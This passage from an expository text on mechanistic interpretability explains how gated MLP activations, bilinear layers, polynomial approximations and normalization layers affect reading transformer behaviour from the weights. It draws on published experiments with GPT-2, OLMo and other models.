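The small activations in the last two rows add up across a layer. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, call a gate closed when its reading is zero or negative. In the ten gated models they examined, between 62% and 83% of gates were closed at a given token. A neuron whose output vector points roughly along its input vector strengthens the direction it reads when its gate is open and slightly weakens that direction when the gate is closed. Most neurons in the middle layers of these models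 are of this kind. As a result, averaged over directions, a gated MLP layer writes against a direction in the residual stream by 15% to 46% of its size, although it amplifies some individual directions.

With ReLU, a researcher can ignore every neuron that is off. In a SwiGLU layer the closed neurons matter collectively, and training can remove their effect only at a price. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan gradually eliminated the negative part of the activation function during further training of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model's loss rose by 0.165. (Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token, so this is a drop of about 15% in that probability.)

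### Sorting neurons by their weights

Some facts about gated neurons do follow from the weights. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, sort neurons by whether they write a direction that they also read. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine between $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ is the same after the double sign reversal. The cosine between $w_{gate}$ and $w_{out}$ changes sign, so only its absolute value is meaningful. With a cutoff of 0.5, the two measures give six classes. The last column shows how many of the 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B belong to each:

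| Class | Cosine of $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ | Absolute cosine of $w_{gate}$ and $w_{out}$ | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 260 |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 122,347 |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | 847 |
| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Below 0.5 | 12,483 |
| Proportional change | In between | Above 0.5 | 23,942 |
| Orthogonal output | In between | Below 0.5 | 192,377 |

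Suppose that $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ both stand for "review" as the next token, and $w_{gate}$ detects that a verb should come next. This is a conditional enrichment neuron, which amplifies any existing evidence for or against "review" when the model predicts a verb. A conditional depletion neuron would reduce that evidence. In a proportional change neuron, the gate detects "review", and the input reading determines how much of "review" the neuron adds or subtracts. An orthogonal output neuron writes in a direction unlike either of the two it reads.

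Gerstner and Schütze applied the scheme to 12 models from the six families named above. It takes less than a minute per model and covers every neuron, whereas an older scheme that looks mainly at output vectors classifies only 2,735 of OLMo-7B's neurons. In all 12 models, conditional enrichment is the dominant form of input-output interaction in the early-middle layers, while the last layers tend towards depletion. About a quarter of all neurons in Llama-3.2-3B write a direction that they read, compared with 45% in OLMo-7B.

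A cosine of 0.5 is far from chance. Two random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, the size of OLMo-7B's residual stream, typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. But a cosine of 0.5 also means that only a quarter of the output vector's squared length lies along the input vector, so a class label may describe a small part of the neuron's output. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that many enrichment neurons add related information, such as "Dublin" when they detect "Ireland".

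The labels also apply only when a neuron's gate is open. When the gate is closed, an enrichment neuron weakly depletes and a depletion neuron weakly enriches. This reversal is common, because most gates are closed at any one token. Gerstner and Schütze found that gates tend to be open less often in neurons whose $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ are more similar.

### A neuron that behaved unexpectedly

Neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B belongs to the depletion class. According to Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, its output vector matches the word "again" and both of its reading vectors match the opposite of "again". (Their earlier paper lists $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ with reversed signs, which describes the same neuron.)

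The two reading vectors have a cosine of 0.72, so their readings would agree in sign about 75% of the time for inputs that point in random directions. On a sample of 20 million tokens, however, the gate reading was positive and the input reading negative in 67.7% of cases, so the neuron usually subtracts "again". The strongest examples often come just before words such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later".

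Both readings were negative in 17% of cases, and the strongest of these were the ones clearly related to "again". These strongest cases often occur where "again" is a plausible next word, such as after "once". Both readings are negative when "again" is weakly present in the residual stream. Swish turns the gate reading into a small negative number, and multiplying it by the negative input reading gives a positive activation. The depletion neuron then adds "again", strengthening the word it detects. A ReLU gate would have output zero.

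We can calculate this neuron's response to any given vector from its weights, but not which vectors it will receive. Gerstner and Schütze also combine weights with examples of activating text in their other case studies. They chose neurons they expected to be interpretable, all from the last few layers, so the cases are not a representative sample.

### Removing the Swish

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed studying gated layers that have no nonlinear activation function. In such a bilinear layer, a neuron with reading vectors $w$ and $v$ has the activation

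$$(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x) = x^{\top}\big(w v^{\top}\big)\,x .$$

The entry of $wv^{\top}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ multiplies $x_i x_j$. The entry in row $j$ and column $i$ multiplies $x_j x_i$, which is the same number. Only the sum of the two entries matters, so we can replace each of them with their average. This gives a symmetric matrix that computes the same activation:

$$S = \tfrac12\big(w v^{\top} + v w^{\top}\big).$$

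Take a neuron that multiplies the sum of two inputs by their difference. Its reading vectors are $w = (1, 1)$ and $v = (1, -1)$, and

$$w v^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The off-diagonal entries cancel, which leaves $(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2) = x_1^2 - x_2^2$. The formula is exact for every input. If we apply ReLU to the first factor, it is correct only where $x_1 + x_2$ is at least zero, which is half of the plane. If we apply Swish, it is correct only along the lines where the activation is zero:

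| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | No activation function | ReLU on the sum | Swish on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 8 | 8 | 7.86 |
| (−3, −1) | 8 | 0 | 0.14 |
| (1, 3) | −8 | −8 | −7.86 |
| (1, −3) | −8 | 0 | −0.95 |

*CP-MLPs* (Arefin, Heidari and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difference in terms of polynomials. A gated neuron with ReLU is quadratic within each region of inputs where the activation pattern stays fixed. A SwiGLU neuron has no such regions, and near zero it equals an infinite series of terms of degree 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The degree-2 term is half the bilinear product.

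For a whole bilinear layer, let $p_k$ be the output vector of neuron $k$ and $S_k$ its symmetric matrix. The layer's output along any chosen direction $u$ is

$$x^{\top} Q_u\, x, \qquad Q_u = \sum_k (u\cdot p_k)\, S_k .$$

No activation pattern appears in this formula. The sign ambiguity has gone too, because reversing the signs of $p_k$ and one reading vector leaves $Q_u$ unchanged. (Layers with biases fit the same formula if we append a constant 1 to the input. Without biases, a bilinear layer gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$.)

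### Exact, but still dependent on context

An exact formula does not give each feature a fixed effect. Suppose the input contains feature $f$ with strength $a$ and feature $g$ with strength $b$, so that $x = af + bg$. The output along $u$ is then

$$a^2\, f^{\top}Q_u f \;+\; 2ab\, f^{\top}Q_u g \;+\; b^2\, g^{\top}Q_u g .$$

Because of the middle term, the effect of $f$ still depends on the strength of $g$. Suppose $f^{\top}Q_u g$ is 0.5 and the other two coefficients are zero. Then strengths of 2 for $f$ and 3 for $g$ produce an output of 6, but either feature alone produces an output of zero.

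Unlike in a ReLU layer, though, features affect the output only individually and in pairs, and each pair has one fixed coefficient that we can calculate from the weights. A third feature adds its own terms but doesn't change the coefficient for $f$ and $g$.

With 2,048 input features, the resulting table has about 2.1 million coefficients for every output feature, counting each input feature's interaction with itself. If 30 input features are active on a token, 465 of these coefficients contribute.

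### Reading the matrix through its eigenvectors

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, shorten the description by changing the directions in which they write it. Every symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions $v_i$ of length 1, its eigenvectors, in which all the cross terms vanish. With the corresponding eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, the output becomes a weighted sum of squares:

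$$x^{\top}Q_u\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2 .$$

For $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ the eigenvectors are the two axes, with eigenvalues 1 and −1. For the product $x_1x_2$ they are the two diagonals:

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 - \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 .$$

If only $x_1$ is present, the two squares are equal and cancel. If both inputs are present with equal strength, the second square is zero and only the positive term remains. A bilinear layer can therefore compute something like a logical AND.

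Arefin and colleagues prove that one bilinear neuron supplies at most one positive and one negative squared term. An output whose matrix has five positive and three negative eigenvalues therefore needs at least five neurons, the larger of the two numbers. However, the eigenvectors don't determine the neurons, because different sets of neurons can produce the same matrix.

Pearce and colleagues first tried the method on image classifiers with one bilinear layer. On a standard set of handwritten digits, only a small fraction of each digit's eigenvalues were large, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. Displayed as images, the leading eigenvectors for the digit 5 pick out its horizontal top stroke and its lower curve. Models trained separately had similar leading eigenvectors, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9.

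The eigenvectors also revealed flaws in models trained without added noise. Some of these models' eigenvectors put large weights on pixels at the edge of the image that are almost always blank. Pearce and colleagues used this pattern to design a mask of edge pixels that made a model misclassify digits, and they did not have to run the model to do so.

Another test used a task with a known answer. A public interpretability challenge had asked participants to work out the rule behind a classifier that outputs "true" when an image resembles a hidden picture of a 1, or that picture's negative. Earlier solvers had used the training data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same task, and the eigenvector with its one large positive eigenvalue showed the hidden picture. They could not apply the method to the original classifier because it was not bilinear.

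### Results in language models

Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with bilinear MLP layers on simple children's stories. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in the input and output of an MLP layer, then calculated the interactions between them from the layer's weights. One output feature is active on words such as "not" and "never" and promotes positive words such as "good" and "safe". Its strongest positive interactions pair a feature for negation with a feature that promotes negative words. These two kinds of feature have a notable effect only in combination, when they reverse the sentiment of the predicted word.

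The matrix for this feature has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, and it works by the cancellation described above for $x_1x_2$. A formula with just these two terms had a correlation of 0.76 with the feature's activation on tokens where the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues say they picked this example because it was clear.

They also examined many features in the small model and two larger ones, with 162 and 335 million parameters. One eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with a feature's activation, and with two eigenvectors most features exceeded 0.75. These figures again cover only tokens on which the feature is active, and correlations are generally lower on other tokens. A correlation of 0.75 leaves about 44% of the variation unexplained.

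Dropping the smaller eigenvalues makes the description approximate, but we can still bound the error from the weights. For every input $x$, the error is at most the largest absolute value among the dropped eigenvalues times the squared length of $x$. If that value is 0.05 and the squared length is 512, the error can be up to 25.6. Such a bound may be too loose to be useful.

How simple the matrices are depends partly on the features chosen. Pearce and colleagues trained five sparse autoencoders on the same layer, each for twice as long as the one before. The average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while reconstruction quality barely changed. Since the autoencoders learn their features from text, the output directions in these experiments do not come from the weights alone. In a shallow classifier, the outputs themselves, such as the ten digits, can serve as directions.

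An eigenvector also may not stand for a single property. Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular, unlike the features of a network with superposition. When several eigenvalues are equal, the eigenvectors aren't unique. For example, the output $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ is the sum of squared components along any two perpendicular directions in the plane.

### What bilinear layers cost

These advantages require a model with bilinear layers, and such models perform slightly worse for the same amount of training data. Pearce and colleagues compared six-layer models of about 30 million parameters and found a final loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. The SwiGLU model needed 6% less data to match the bilinear one. But bilinear layers are faster to compute, and when both models trained for the same length of time, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.336 with SwiGLU.

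At about 500 million parameters, models with bilinear and SwiGLU MLP layers reached a loss of 3.0 on web text after almost the same amount of training. Bilinear MLP layers still leave the softmax function in the attention layers. Replacing that as well, with a version that multiplies two sets of attention scores, raised the amount of data needed by about 4%. This figure is uncertain. The new attention layers added about 10% more parameters and ran on less optimised software, and the training settings came from a project that had tuned them for softmax attention. Smaller models with the new attention layers did much worse. (Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use both replacements to build whole transformers out of polynomials, which for deep networks are too large to write out in full.)

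Lyu and colleagues analysed simple two-layer networks and attributed the advantage of gated units mainly to faster training, which results from multiplying by a second, linear function of the input. Bilinear MLP layers keep this multiplication, which may explain why they reduce performance only slightly.

An existing model can also become bilinear through further training. Pearce and colleagues write Swish with an adjustable constant, as $z/(1+e^{-\beta z})$, which is the usual function at $\beta = 1$ and $z/2$ at $\beta = 0$. They lowered $\beta$ from 1 to 0 in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, over 120 million tokens of text, then trained it on 280 million more. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same further training with $\beta$ kept at 1. The gap was still shrinking when training ended, and they tried only one schedule.

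A different design may avoid this drawback. In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) trained networks that select a tiny fraction of a large pool of neurons for each input. Removing the neurons' nonlinear function improved efficiency and interpretability. But the selection depends on the input and acts like an activation pattern, so the network is not a single polynomial.

### Approximating an existing layer by a polynomial

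A researcher who can't retrain a model can instead approximate an existing layer with the closest quadratic function. Belrose and Rigg (2025) derive formulas for this function in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, for both ordinary and gated MLP layers. They assume that the inputs are Gaussian, with a known mean and known correlations. The weighted sums that each neuron computes from these inputs are then Gaussian too, so the averages needed for a least-squares fit reduce to integrals over a single variable. Unlike training a transcoder, the calculation doesn't require samples of the layer's outputs.

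For a single ReLU neuron whose reading $z$ has a standard Gaussian distribution, the best quadratic is

$$\text{ReLU}(z) \approx 0.20 + 0.50\,z + 0.20\,z^2 .$$

The quadratic accounts for 97% of the variance in the neuron's output, while the best straight line accounts for 73%. The fit is good only for typical readings. At $z = -10$, the neuron outputs 0 but the quadratic gives about 15.

The fit is also poor for neurons that are rarely on. If a bias shifts the neuron's threshold to $z = 1$, it is on 16% of the time and the best quadratic accounts for 80% of the variance. With the threshold at $z = 2$, it is on 2.3% of the time and the best quadratic accounts for only 35%. A parabola cannot stay flat over most of its range and then rise sharply. Sparse features like those transcoders learn behave much like the neuron with the high threshold.

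Belrose and Rigg tested their method on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on handwritten digits. Quadratic functions accounted for more than 95% of the variance in its outputs on synthetic inputs that imitated the digits. The exact calculation was too large even for these small images, so they started from a simplified solution and improved it by training on synthetic samples.

The approximations captured something the original network uses. Belrose and Rigg took the best linear approximation and found the ten directions in the input that affect it. When they removed the four most important directions from the images, the original network's accuracy fell below 50%. When they removed all ten, it did little better than guessing, although a person could still read the digits.

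Belrose and Rigg did not test transformers, whose inputs may be far from Gaussian. Adding higher-degree terms would improve a poor fit, but the number of terms grows too quickly. With a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, each output has about 8.4 million quadratic terms and 11.5 billion cubic ones. They consider degree 2 the practical limit, and acknowledge that their approach alone can do little for a layer that no quadratic function fits well.

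## Normalization layers tie every component to every other

While an activation function affects what one neuron passes on, a normalization layer affects what every later component receives, because it divides the whole residual stream by a number that depends on everything in the stream so far. This keeps the numbers inside a network at a steady size, which makes training more stable. GPT-2 small has 25 normalization layers, with one before each of its 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, and one before the unembedding.

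### What merges into the weights and what does not

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm. For a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers with mean $\mu$, it computes

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma(x)} \odot \gamma + \beta, \qquad \sigma(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac1d \sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2 + \epsilon}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Training sets the gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$, and the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which leaves out the mean and the bias:

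$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{r(x)} \odot \gamma, \qquad r(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac1d \lVert x\rVert^2 + \epsilon}.$$

Most of this is harmless to a reading of the weights. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by a fixed matrix $C$, and applying the gain is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix $D_\gamma$. If the next layer reads with the matrix $W$, it receives

$$W\,\text{LN}(x) = \frac{(W D_\gamma C)\,x}{\sigma(x)} + W\beta .$$

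The product in brackets is a single matrix that we can calculate once from the weights. The term $W\beta$ is a constant, so it acts as an ordinary bias, which leaves only the division by $\sigma(x)$.

*Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (Guo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) instead merges the mean subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream. It subtracts each column's mean from its entries, so a column (5, 1, 3) becomes (2, −2, 0). Sums of such columns also have a mean of zero, so every vector in the stream does too, and RMSNorm gives exactly the same result as LayerNorm. The models run 2% to 12% faster and their outputs stay the same for every input, so the two kinds of layer pose the same problem for anyone reading the weights.

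Batch normalization, an older method, does not have this problem. After training, it divides by a constant, which we can merge into the weights as we can with the gain. LayerNorm and RMSNorm instead calculate their divisor, the normalization scale, separately for each token.

### A component can matter without a connection

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, $\epsilon$ is zero and all gains are 1. One component writes (3, 0), and a later layer reads the first coordinate through RMSNorm. The scale is $\sqrt{9/2} \approx 2.12$, so the layer reads 3/2.12, or about 1.41.

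Now a second component writes (0, 4). This vector is orthogonal to the direction that the later layer reads, so the virtual weight from the second component to that reading is zero. But the stream now contains (3, 4), which raises the scale to $\sqrt{25/2} \approx 3.54$ and cuts the layer's reading by 40%, to 0.85.

In general, if the components write vectors $c_1, c_2, \ldots$ to the stream, a layer that reads along direction $u$ receives

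$$\frac{\sum_k u\cdot c_k}{r(x)}, \qquad r(x)^2 = \tfrac1d \sum_k\sum_l c_k\cdot c_l + \epsilon .$$

The numerator sums the direct contributions that virtual weights describe, but the denominator depends on every component, including those whose virtual weight to the reading layer is zero.

The scale also affects comparisons between layers. *Circuit Tracing* notes that in many models the length of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer. One conjecture is that this growth lets a layer add new information by writing contributions large enough to outweigh old ones. If the length doubles between two layers, normalization makes an unchanged contribution count half as much in the later one, so equal virtual weights into the two layers do not mean equal influence.

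### Which claims survive the division

The scale is a single positive number for each token, which limits the damage. At the final normalization layer, it divides all direct contributions to the scores at one position by the same amount. The sign of each contribution stays the same, and so does their ranking. With RMSNorm, the ranking of the tokens themselves also survives, so the scale never changes which token is the most likely. (With LayerNorm it can, because the model adds the constant $W\beta$ after the division.)

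The three-token model with its copying head shows what remains of an input-independent claim. Without normalization, "York" outscores "City" after "New" by at least 1 point in every text. Suppose we add RMSNorm before the unembedding:

| Text | Lead of "York" over "City" before division | Normalization scale | Lead after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New" | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| "City New", with attention split equally | 1.5 | 0.79 | 1.90 |

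"York" still outscores "City" in every text. In the worst case, where the head reads only "City", the stream contains (2, 1) and the lead is 0.63. But of the two texts in the table, the first had the larger lead before the division and has the smaller one after it, so we can no longer use the weights alone to compare contributions at different positions or in different texts.

The sizes of the scores also change, which makes the softmax probabilities more or less concentrated. If one token's lead over its only rival fell from 1.41 to 0.85, like the reading in the two-dimensional example, its probability would fall from 80% to 70%.

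Inside the network, the scale can determine whether a neuron fires. Suppose a ReLU neuron reads the first coordinate with a bias of −1. When only the first component writes, the neuron's pre-activation is 0.41, so it fires. When the second component also writes, the pre-activation falls to −0.15 and the neuron does not fire. Without a bias, the scale could not change whether the neuron fires, because it would not affect the sign of the pre-activation.

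Attention patterns depend on the normalization scale at several positions, so even the ranking of tokens by attention can change. Suppose a head's raw scores for two earlier tokens are 6 and 4, and the scales at those positions are 3 and 1. Dividing by the scales gives 2 and 4, so the head attends more to the second token.

Normalization also makes weights easier to read in one respect. After RMSNorm, with the gain merged into the next matrix, a vector of $d$ numbers has a squared length of at most $d$, whatever the input. The error bound for dropping eigenvalues in a bilinear layer depends on this squared length, which has no automatic limit in a network without normalization.

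### Neurons that work only through the scale

Language models contain neurons that behave like the component that wrote (0, 4). *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies neurons in the last MLP layer whose output vectors are unusually long but have almost no effect on the relative scores of tokens. Training penalises large weights, so the length of these vectors suggests that the neurons do something useful.

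The unembedding matrix gives about a dozen of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small's residual stream almost no effect on any score, and these neurons write almost exclusively to those dimensions. Their output makes the residual stream vector longer, so the final normalization layer divides by a larger number and all scores shrink. This spreads probability more evenly across tokens, usually without changing which token is most likely. Researchers call these neurons confidence neurons or entropy neurons.

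To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once letting the normalization scale change in response and once holding it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the effect on the model's loss was about the same either way. For six confidence neurons, holding the scale fixed made the effect much smaller, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of it. On repeated sequences, where induction heads make the model's predictions very confident, these neurons reduce that confidence, which limits the loss when a prediction is wrong.

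Stolfo and colleagues also found confidence neurons in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B. A researcher who looked only at these neurons' virtual weights to the scores would dismiss them as useless. A researcher who takes the division into account can find them from the weights, because a long output vector in those nearly unused dimensions can only act through the scale. How much such a neuron lowers confidence on a particular text still depends on what else is in the stream.

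### Freezing the scale

The usual remedy is to freeze the normalization scale at the values it takes on a given text, as Golden does. A token's score then splits exactly into contributions from the components, but the split holds only for those scale values.

When researchers ask what a component does, however, they usually mean what would change without it, and removing a component changes the scale. In the two-dimensional example, the frozen calculation gives the second component a contribution of zero to the first coordinate, but removing the component raises the reading by 0.57.

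Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 text sequences. They compared each head's frozen-scale contribution to the correct token's score with the actual change in that score when they subtracted the head's output and recalculated the scale. On average, the two differed by 49% of the average size of the actual change (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). The error in the predicted probabilities may be smaller, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output.

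This error comes from the final layer alone. When researchers freeze the scales throughout a model, errors can build up. *Circuit Tracing* tested its transcoder-based substitute, which has frozen scales, by making the same small changes to the substitute and the original model, with attention patterns frozen in both, and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew over further layers. The direction of the effects drifted gradually, but their size could be far off.

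*Circuit Tracing* suggests that the missing denominators may explain the errors in size. This is plausible because, in the original model, a large change also raises the scale it is divided by, which limits its effect. If we add (30, 0) to a stream containing (3, 4), a layer with normalization receives 1.40 as the first coordinate. With the scale frozen at 3.54, it receives 9.33. The experiment did not separate this cause from errors in the transcoder features.

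### Removing normalization from a trained model

If the scale were the same for every token, freezing it would not change the model's output. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) observes that the scale in GPT-2 varies fairly little, except at the first token of a text and at the marker between documents, where it tends to be much larger. Replacing all the scales with constants at once still broke the model, and the loss stayed far above 20, compared with about 3 normally. Replacing them gradually during further training worked.

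Baroni and colleagues developed this into a procedure for all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters:

1. Train the complete model a little further on web text.
2. In the normalization layer before the first MLP layer, replace $\sigma(x)$ with its current average over all tokens, and keep that constant from then on.
3. Train until the loss settles, then do the same for the next MLP layer, and continue to the last.
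4. Repeat this for the normalization that feeds the queries and keys of each attention layer, and for the normalization that feeds the values.
5. Replace the final normalization layer.

An extra penalty during training discourages differences in scale between tokens. At the end, each former normalization layer is linear and merges completely into the neighbouring matrices. The table compares the resulting models with copies that had the same amount of further training but kept their normalization layers. The figures are losses on web text and on a second, more varied collection called the Pile, from which Baroni and colleagues removed sequences containing tokens that never occur in the web text:

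| Model | Web text, with normalization | Web text, without | Filtered Pile, with normalization | Filtered Pile, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The differences are small but not trivial. Heimersheim estimated that a loss increase of 0.05 is equivalent to shrinking GPT-2 small from 117 million to 93 million parameters, and did not expect developers to accept it in a commercial model. Further training did not close the gap. The loss also spiked after removals, some runs failed completely, and the larger models needed expensive tuning of the schedule.

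The largest model without normalization, GPT-2 XL, failed badly on unusual text. Its average loss on the unfiltered Pile was 130.2, compared with 2.44 for the original. Its median loss was almost normal, at 1.09 compared with 1.01, and 99.9% of its losses were below 49, so the remaining 0.1% must average roughly 100,000 or more. Normalization limits the length of the vector that reaches the unembedding, which limits the scores. Without it, a rare input can make the scores enormous. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants claims that hold on every input, even though it hardly appears in tests on ordinary text.

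The models also became overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, the entropy of the predictions, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. One reason is that the confidence neurons no longer have a scale to act on. Fixing the three strongest at their average activation changed the loss of the original GPT-2 medium but had no effect on the model without normalization. Baroni and colleagues think this alone doesn't explain such a large increase in confidence.

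Removing normalization also changed other internal quantities. In the original GPT-2 medium, the vector at the first token grows to a length of about 3,600, but in the model without normalization it stays between about 300 and 500. The share of attention heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55% to 45%. A model without normalization is therefore similar but not equivalent to the original, and findings about its weights might not apply to the original. Heimersheim leaves this question open, and argues that understanding any capable language model would be a major success.

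Networks may still need the division for some computations, even if removing it raises loss only slightly. The power method, for example, finds a matrix's main eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and rescaling the result. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) proves that training cannot make a simplified transformer layer without normalization perform a step of this method exactly, even when each step has its own training target.

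### What removal improves for a researcher

In the models without normalization, the error in direct contributions to the scores fell from 49% to exactly zero. Removing a component from the final sum changes each score by just that component's contribution.

Attribution patching, another common technique, did not improve. It estimates the results of activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another and is slow when there are many vectors to test. The estimate uses the slopes of the output and assumes that the output changes in a straight line. Normalization seemed a likely source of error because it cancels any change in a vector's length, which makes the slope in the vector's own direction zero.

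Baroni and colleagues compared the two techniques on 480 prompts in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right name. The estimates were about equally inaccurate with and without normalization, with an average improvement per layer of −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082). The errors probably come from the nonlinear steps that remain after normalization is removed, which are the softmax in the attention layers and the activation functions in the MLP layers.

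### Gradual removal and the role of the final layer

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, phase out many normalization layers together. They replace each one with a mixture,

$$g\,\frac{x}{r(x)}\odot\gamma \;+\; (1-g)\,c\,x\odot\tilde\gamma ,$$

and lower $g$ smoothly from 1 to 0 during training. At $g = 1$ this is RMSNorm, and at $g = 0$ it is a fixed multiplication. Before lowering $g$, they choose the constant $c$ that brings the two terms as close together as possible on average.

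Applied to GPT-2, with LayerNorm in place of RMSNorm, this gave losses similar to those of the layer-by-layer method. When they kept only the final normalization layer, the losses on web text were 3.058, 2.755, 2.628 and 2.514 from the smallest model to the largest. When they removed that layer too, the losses were 3.069, 2.772, 2.623 and 2.531. On the unfiltered Pile, their two versions of GPT-2 XL had losses of 2.53 and 2.65, with no trace of the earlier failure. That failure was therefore not an inevitable result of removing normalization, though an average over one collection of text cannot rule out similar failures elsewhere. (Using a related method, Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removed all 25 layers from a modified model of GPT-2's size to make automatic proofs about it easier.)

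Kanavalau and colleagues also explain why the final normalization layer is harder to remove than the others. With that layer in place, making the last vector longer doesn't change the scores, so it can't reduce the loss. Without the layer, training can reduce the loss just by scaling up all the scores. Suppose the correct token scores 1 and the only other token scores 0. The model then gives the correct token a probability of 73%, for a loss of 0.31. Doubling the vector's length doubles both scores, which raises the probability to 88% and lowers the loss to 0.13, even though the model has learned nothing new.

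They prove that this pressure exists whenever the correct token has the highest score. In their experiments, the scores of models without a final normalization layer grew rapidly unless a penalty kept the vectors near a fixed length. Baroni and colleagues used a penalty that makes lengths similar across tokens but doesn't fix their overall size, so the same pressure may have contributed to their models' overconfidence.

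Keeping only the final normalization layer is an attractive compromise for reading weights. In GPT-2 small, this leaves one normalization layer out of 25. No neuron or attention pattern then depends on a normalization scale, and the one remaining scale doesn't change the ranking of direct contributions at each position.

### Replacements that work on each number separately

Another approach is to train models without normalization from the start. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaces each normalization layer with Dynamic Tanh, which passes every coordinate through an S-shaped curve:

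$$\text{DyT}(x) = \gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta .$$

Training sets the constant $\alpha$. The layer does not compute a scale from its input, so a large value in one coordinate does not affect the others. In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched for better curves and chose Derf, which uses the error function, $\text{erf}(\alpha x + s)$. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, the loss was 2.94 with either LayerNorm or Derf and 2.97 with Dynamic Tanh.

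Other papers report less favourable results for Dynamic Tanh. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) trained models with 64 million parameters. Dynamic Tanh did better than LayerNorm on one million tokens of training text, because it limited memorisation, but much worse on 118 million, with a loss of 4.31 compared with 3.63. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (Byun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes Dynamic Tanh as fragile in deep models. It proposes an alternative that uses statistics of the input to limit the values fed into the tanh curve, so each output again depends on the rest of the vector.

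These curves do not make the weights easier to read. Dynamic Tanh solves the problem in the (3, 0) and (0, 4) example because the two contributions use different coordinates, but features are directions that usually spread over many coordinates. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the curve turns a contribution of (2, 2) into (0.76, 0.76), and a later layer that reads it by adding the two coordinates gets 1.52. Adding the orthogonal contribution (2, −2) changes the stream to (4, 0), which the curve turns into (0.96, 0). The sum is now 0.96, so an orthogonal contribution has again weakened the reading by more than a third.

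In one respect, Dynamic Tanh makes the problem worse than RMSNorm does. RMSNorm multiplies the whole vector by one positive number, while Dynamic Tanh in effect multiplies each coordinate by its own number. In GPT-2 small, that makes 768 input-dependent multipliers per token at each layer, much like an activation pattern. As a result, even the ranking of direct contributions at the final layer depends on the input.

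Replacing the curve with a straight line would solve this, but Chen and colleagues found that training diverged when they tried it in a transformer-based image classifier. Cutting the line off at −1 and 1 gave an accuracy of 82.2%, almost the same as LayerNorm's 82.3%. Unbounded curves worked only if they grew very slowly. Some limit on large values therefore seems necessary early in training, but the GPT-2 experiments show that a trained model can learn to do without one.

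### Gated units and newer models

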